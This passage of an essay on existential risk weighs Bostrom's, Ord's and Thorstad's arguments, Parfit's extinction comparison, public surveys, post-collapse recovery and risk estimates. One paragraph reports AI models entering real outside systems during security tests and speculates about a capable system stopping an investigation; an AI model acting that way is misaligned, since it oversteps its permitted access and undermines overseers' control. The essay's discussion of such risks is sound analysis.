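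He also doubts that so many future people will exist. Demographers look at how many children people will have, rather than how many people the Earth could support, as Bostrom does. Women had more than five children on average in 1965 and have about 2.3 now. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if the average settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. The childless world would then arrive slowly, through choices people make without thinking about extinction. Extending one trend over many centuries is risky, and Thorstad invites his readers to be sceptical about it.

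Ord replied to *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* in the comments on its forum post. He agrees that lasting a billion years requires a very low risk, but points out that the nautilus has survived for 500 million. The precaution under discussion only has to help humanity survive until the risk falls that low, not lower it that far itself. Ord says that a one-in-a-million chance of such a fall would be enough for Bostrom's calculation to work.

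This is too generous to the smaller figure. A one-in-a-million chance of 10^16 lives is worth 10^10 lives, and 10^-8 of that is a hundred lives. If the chance were one in ten, which is closer to what Ord seems to believe, the result would be ten million. With 10^52 lives, even the one-in-a-million chance gives 10^38. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues similarly in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025) that some real chance of risk falling almost to zero keeps the expected value enormous, however much Thorstad's corrections reduce it.

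So the defence works best if humanity settles space or builds conscious machines, and most of its value comes from outcomes that may be very unlikely. Ord sees this difficulty and suggests that a better criticism would have accepted the estimates as expected values (EV) and argued that "we should be suspicious of EV".

Clark's argument also depends on the risk falling. At the end of the series he says the next century or two look like the most dangerous in human history, and that descendants who get through them will easily deal with whatever follows. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis and acknowledges that it is one way to keep the value of reducing risk high. Bostrom's reasons for thinking a mature civilisation would be safe, such as its spread over many worlds, give the hypothesis some support. But nobody has seen a civilisation get that far, and Clark presents a hopeful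 assumption as a finding.

### Reasons that need no sum

Ord concedes that if risk stays high, the benefit of reducing it falls from "overwhelming" to "large" and approaches the value of protecting people who already exist. That value is considerable, because cutting this century's risk of sudden extinction by one percentage point would save, on average, about 80 million people now alive.

Bostrom also offers reasons that don't depend on totals. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who in 1989 based ethics in this area on a commitment to "the future of humanity as a vast project". The project includes the pursuit of a more just society, knowledge and art, and the hope that our grandchildren will have grandchildren of their own. Adams thinks we owe it some loyalty. Bostrom adds that we may have a duty to our ancestors to preserve and pass on what they left us. An existential catastrophe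 would also frustrate many people's strong preferences, and most people would probably vote to prevent one if they thought it over. And if a small genocide is wrong and a large one is at least as wrong, killing everyone is presumably wrong too.

Several of these reasons no longer apply in the childless world. If everyone truly agrees, the decision goes against no strong preference and no majority, and nobody commits a crime. But Adams's project still ends, and the living still fail in any duty they have to their ancestors. This seems closer to what most people would feel, which is that something important had been lost but nothing like 10^16 murders had taken place. Clark comes close to Adams's view when he ends the series by mourning a world with no one to sing songs, write books or laugh at jokes.

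These reasons aren't enough to put preventing extinction ahead of every other cause. Bostrom accepts that its priority may vary a great deal between moral theories, and he cites James Lenman, who thinks it largely doesn't matter when humankind dies out, as long as it isn't too soon.

Even people who accept one of these reasons have little incentive to act on it. Clark later describes future people as free riders, who would benefit from our precautions but cannot pay us for them. The idea comes from Bostrom, who treats safety from existential risk as a global public good, meaning that nobody can be excluded from it and one person's safety doesn't reduce another's. Markets supply too little of such goods because whoever pays for them gets only a small part of the benefit. A country that built a defence against asteroids, for example, would protect every other country for free. Even a world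 government would get little of the benefit, because most of the people who gain haven't been born. Bostrom imagines quadrillions of happy descendants who would pay us astronomical sums to be slightly more careful, if they could. The term "free rider" fits today's governments better than future people, because it usually means someone who could contribute and doesn't.

Ord told Clark that governments, even one as large as the UK's, tend to see saving civilisation as beyond their remit and too big for a five-year election cycle. According to another comment in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, voters and governments usually give little weight to people not yet conceived, and care relatively little even about living people in other countries. Ord thinks this can change. He says concern for the environment was not really part of common-sense morality either, but within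 a generation children everywhere were growing up with it. Clark points to Rachel Carson's 1962 book on pesticides, *Silent Spring*, and to the environmental agencies that governments set up within a decade. But the voters who wanted action on pesticides could see the damage in their own lifetimes, whereas the people missing from Bostrom's sum would never be alive to complain.

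## Why extinction differs from a disaster that leaves survivors

Clark explains what is special about extinction by describing a disaster that leaves survivors. In his scenario, a climate catastrophe cuts the world's population from ten billion to 100 million. The survivors remember steel and turbines, and in about ten thousand years their descendants have rebuilt what was lost. That is only a hundred-thousandth of the billion years that Bostrom thinks humanity could have on Earth.

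Clark's catastrophe kills 99 per cent of humanity, the same share as in a comparison by Derek Parfit that Bostrom quotes. Parfit considers three outcomes, each worse than the one before: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the step from 99 to 100 per cent was much bigger than the step from peace to 99 per cent, though he expected most people to think the opposite.

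Parfit's answer depends on how much weight we give to the people who might have descended from the last survivors. If we count only deaths, he looks wrong, because in a world of ten billion the first step kills 9.9 billion people and the second kills another 100 million. His answer also depends on the survivors recovering. If they would never rebuild, most of the loss he assigns to the second step has already happened in the first.

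### How the public answers Parfit's question

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put a version of Parfit's question to the British and American public in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, and found that he was right about most people. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the death toll from 99 per cent to 80 per cent to make recovery more plausible. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst, as most did, then said which difference was greater.

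Other groups answered altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third version included a reminder that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. In a fourth, survivors would recover and have a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The table shows the percentage who thought extinction uniquely bad, meaning they judged the second difference greater.

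| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People who put existential risk first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| Sterility | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Wonderful future | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences. The last version had the largest effect, but it changed two things at once by guaranteeing both recovery and a wonderful future. In the plain version, participants had to guess whether the survivors would recover, and anyone who doubted it could reasonably choose the first difference while caring a great deal about the future. The reminder is a better test because participants were told only that recovery was possible. It roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely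 bad, but half of the British participants and most of the Americans still disagreed.

Sterility made less difference to the Americans, and the rise from 19 to 29 per cent wasn't statistically significant. Concern about violent death therefore can't be the whole explanation, though being unable to have children also harms people now alive. The figure of 86 per cent comes from only 28 people, whom the researchers recruited through an effective altruism newsletter and groups devoted to existential risk. People who already think this way may take up the cause, or they may learn to think this way after they join.

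People can agree that extinction would be terrible without putting its prevention first. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 251 Americans to rank eight issues, and reducing extinction risk came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In another of their surveys, the median American gave extinction a 5 per cent chance over the next hundred years, but thought the chance would have to be 30 per cent for preventing it to be society's top priority. Among Chinese respondents, the medians were 15 and 40 per cent.

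Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's minds. They asked half of a sample of 1,000 Americans to think first about a threat to a city of a million people, which should make the scale of extinction more obvious. This lowered the median chance of extinction that people required before giving it top priority from 20 to 9.5 per cent, but had no detectable effect on how they divided resources between extinction and other issues. In a separate experiment, a 10- to 15-minute lesson in expected value didn't change participants' priorities either. A ten-part podcast might do better, but Clark can't count on people acting once they understand what is at stake.

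### Would the survivors rebuild?

Clark assumes that his survivors will recover, but Bostrom lists "unrecovered collapse" as one form of permanent stagnation. In 2002 Bostrom suggested that survivors might be unable to rebuild if earlier generations had used up the coal, oil and minerals that are easiest to extract, though he added that surviving information could help them. Clark himself allows in the TechRadar interview that survivors might not recover.

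The ten thousand years in his scenario are hard to reconcile with the memory of steel and turbines. Farming began roughly twelve thousand years ago, so people starting again from nothing might need about that long, and people helped by the memory should be much faster. If they did take ten thousand years, they would have to pass the memory down through some 400 generations, for about twice as long as writing has existed.

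Survivors might also remember turbines without being able to build one. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) compares this to knowing that something is a bicycle without knowing how to ride it. Survivors might find a carefully stocked archive and need a long time to understand it.

The same paper simulates collapse and recovery over 1,000 years in ten imagined futures. A civilisation draws on a stock of resources and collapses when the stock runs out or a random hazard strikes. It then lies dormant before starting again with a fraction of the original stock. In "Living with the Land", for example, the stock begins at 600 units and falls by 2.5 a year, so the first collapse comes after 240 years. After a century of dormancy, only a tenth of the original stock returns, which lasts 24 years. This civilisation is active for about 38 per cent of the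 millennium, but would be active for about 70 per cent if 80 per cent of the stock returned each time.

Seven of the ten futures collapsed in every run. But the model can't show whether survivors would recover, because it assumes they always do, usually within about a century. Even the random events that Blanco and colleagues call existential hazards lead to a recovery, so they aren't existential in Bostrom's sense. The researchers also chose most of the numbers to suit each story rather than basing them on observation. Still, the simulation suggests that preserving resources through a collapse may matter more than shortening the dormant period.

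History offers some evidence about whether recovery would happen at all. *How long until recovery after collapse?* divides the development of civilisation into three stages: from foraging to farming villages, from villages to states like medieval England, and from states to a global civilisation. Recovery is most doubtful at the last stage. *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse* reports an argument by the philosopher Karim Jebari that many societies took up farming independently but only one industrialised, even though China and Bengal seem to have had most of the usual ingredients. Industrialisation may therefore have depended on luck that survivors couldn't count on.

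A single case is weak evidence, however. Once Britain had industrialised, its methods spread so quickly that other societies had little chance to industrialise independently. We would therefore see only one case even if industrialisation had been likely. Clark's survivors would also know that industrialisation was possible, which nobody in China or Bengal knew.

Survivors of a global collapse might have nobody to relearn lost skills from. *How we could survive in a post‑collapse world* (Rost, 2025) contrasts the local collapses of the Roman Empire and the Maya with today's climate crisis. When Rome fell, other societies carried on, and people could relearn lost skills from them.

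*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* requires anyone who calls a collapse permanent to explain why rebuilding would remain impossible, because a long disruption doesn't prove permanence. Nobody has explained this for a disaster like Clark's, so recovery seems more likely than not. Even so, if the survivors had a 10 per cent chance of never recovering, killing 99 per cent of people would destroy, on average, a tenth of humanity's future. If that chance were above 50 per cent, the first of Parfit's steps would be the bigger one even by his own reasoning.

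### Trial and error

Even a disaster that kills 99 per cent of people leaves someone to ask what went wrong. Clark gives the example of a chemist whose experiment goes wrong. The chemist, or at worst the chemist's colleagues, can find the mistake and do things differently next time, but extinction would leave nobody to try again.

Bostrom argued in 2002 that people learned to handle dangerous animals, poisonous foods, car accidents and epidemics because these things happened again and again. We can't learn from existential catastrophes that way, so he called for a proactive approach, which means foreseeing new kinds of threat and accepting the cost of decisive prevention. In Effective Altruism's *Fireside Chat with Toby Ord* (2018), Ord likewise describes these as risks we can't let happen even once. Under this approach, the physicists in Farquhar's example would have to think about the large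 bomb while they had only tiny ones.

A purely proactive approach requires a lot of foresight. Enrico Fermi told colleagues in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction was only a remote possibility, and within four years he was overseeing the first reactor, as Wiblin, Koehler and Harris recall in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (2020). If a leading expert can be so wrong about his own field, such an approach will miss some dangers and waste effort on others.

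Smaller failures can partly make up for this. Bostrom concedes in a note that small meteor impacts help us estimate the chance of a large one, but he thinks most serious existential risks have no such precedent. In a 2016 essay for IEET, Steve Fuller argues that humanity is neither powerful enough to annihilate itself nor too weak to recover from its mistakes. Past recoveries can't establish that, because they are evidence only about mistakes that left people able to recover.

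People learn from near misses, but not reliably. Slow messages had made the Cuban Missile Crisis more dangerous, so Kennedy and Khrushchev afterwards set up a direct link between their governments. But in 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a British laboratory through a badly maintained pipe. The laboratory made repairs, got its licence back, and had another leak two weeks later. What people learn can also be dangerous. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse. Publishing the result alerted people to the danger of altered smallpox, but could also have helped anyone who wanted to make it.

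AI companies are now learning from failures of this kind. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its models had entered real outside systems during security tests. The company could investigate because the models had done limited damage and people were still in control. Investigators can learn from such incidents that a test was careless or a model was reckless, but they can't learn what a far more capable system would do if it could stop the investigation.

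### How likely is an existential catastrophe?

Clark calls existential risks "low probability", but also says humanity is entering the most dangerous period in its history. These claims are compatible if he means that each risk is low in any given year. Researchers' estimates of the total risk this century aren't low. In 2013 Bostrom described estimates of 10 to 20 per cent as fairly typical, but warned that such figures rest heavily on subjective judgement and that the most reasonable one might be much higher or lower. Ord estimates the risk at one in six in his 2020 book *The Precipice*.

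Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he put the risk from engineered pandemics at one in 30 and from natural pandemics at one in 10,000. He put the risk from AI at 10 per cent, reasoning that there was about a 50 per cent chance of something more intelligent than humanity appearing within a century and, if it did, a 20 per cent chance that we would permanently lose control of our future. Anyone who accepts that 20 per cent chance of losing control, but now thinks such a system is nearly certain to appear this century, would put the risk from AI alone at about 20 per cent, more than Ord's original total.

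Coleman and colleagues cite a lower estimate, from a 2023 survey in which 80 experts gave a median of 6 per cent for human extinction this century. Ord's figure is higher partly because he also counts catastrophes that people survive. But in the same project as the survey, people with strong records of predicting ordinary events gave a median of about 1 per cent. Nobody knows which group to trust, since skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to extinction, and the experts have no record of successful predictions about it either. Even brilliant people can be far too sure. The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly thought it absolutely certain that there would be a nuclear war and that everyone would die in it.

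Every species that can look back on its history has survived so far, whether it was safe or just lucky. Sandberg is therefore right to dismiss the objection to all these estimates that an existential catastrophe has never happened.

The past does tell us something about natural risks. Ord points out that *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If nature had posed a 1 per cent risk of extinction in each of them, the chance of surviving them all would be

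0.99^2,000 ≈ 0.000000002

or about two in a billion. A species facing that risk would last 100 centuries on average, so very few would be around to look back on 2,000. The natural risk is therefore probably much lower. The same reasoning says little about dangers that people have only recently created. If the risk had been one in six per century ever since 1945, humanity would still have had about an 86 per cent chance of reaching the present.

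Repetition can turn a small risk into a large one. If each experiment has a probability p of releasing a dangerous pathogen, the probability of at least one release in n independent experiments is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a hundred laboratories each ran ten such experiments a year, they would run 100,000 in a century. The chance of at least one release in that time would be 9.5 per cent if each experiment had a one-in-a-million chance of causing one, and 63 per cent if each had a one-in-100,000 chance.

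This supports Clark's worry about laboratory accidents, but a release need not cause extinction. Ord doubts that much of the existential risk from engineered pandemics comes from this kind of research, because the altered viruses are only somewhat worse than natural ones and would still be very unlikely to kill everyone. If one release in a thousand did so, the 9.5 per cent chance of a release would mean about a 0.01 per cent chance of extinction. Ord is more worried about weapons programmes and groups that want to kill everyone.

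### The dangerous period

Carl Sagan blamed the present danger on humanity growing more powerful without growing correspondingly wiser. Ord agrees, and argues that the danger can't last long at its current level. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would have only a 16 per cent chance of surviving ten centuries, so people must either reduce the risk or succumb to it. He accepts that at 1 per cent per century the dangerous period could last much longer. A long future therefore requires lower risk, but his arithmetic doesn't explain why the risk should fall.

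Clark answers that science cannot be halted and that technological maturity will bring safety. Bostrom's example of nanotechnology shows why the period before maturity might be especially dangerous. In 2002 he thought it would be considerably easier to build a destructive self-copying machine than a worldwide defence against one. Humanity would then be vulnerable until the defence worked. This assumes that a defence is possible, and Bostrom himself warned that cures and vaccines might not always keep pace with engineered diseases.

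Bostrom is also more guarded than Clark about halting science. In the same paper he says it is probably impossible to stop a technology with large commercial potential from being developed, at least in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance. But he thinks people can influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order, and that they should try to slow the dangerous ones and speed up those that protect against them. He calls this policy differential technological development. A government that followed it might pay for better vaccines and disease monitoring before it allowed riskier work on viruses.

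By 2013 Bostrom was arguing that a safe future would need technology, insight into how to use it, and good global coordination. He added that more of any one of these isn't always better. A civilisation could reach technological maturity and still waste its future or lose it, so two of his four classes of existential catastrophe come after that point.

Bostrom would class a permanent halt short of technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. *Democratising Risk* treats this view as part of a "techno-utopian" approach. People who reject that approach can judge a halt by whether it would work and what its drawbacks would be. Even people who accept the approach can support a temporary halt. Bostrom argues that long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely, but this argument would have little practical use if nobody could slow science down.
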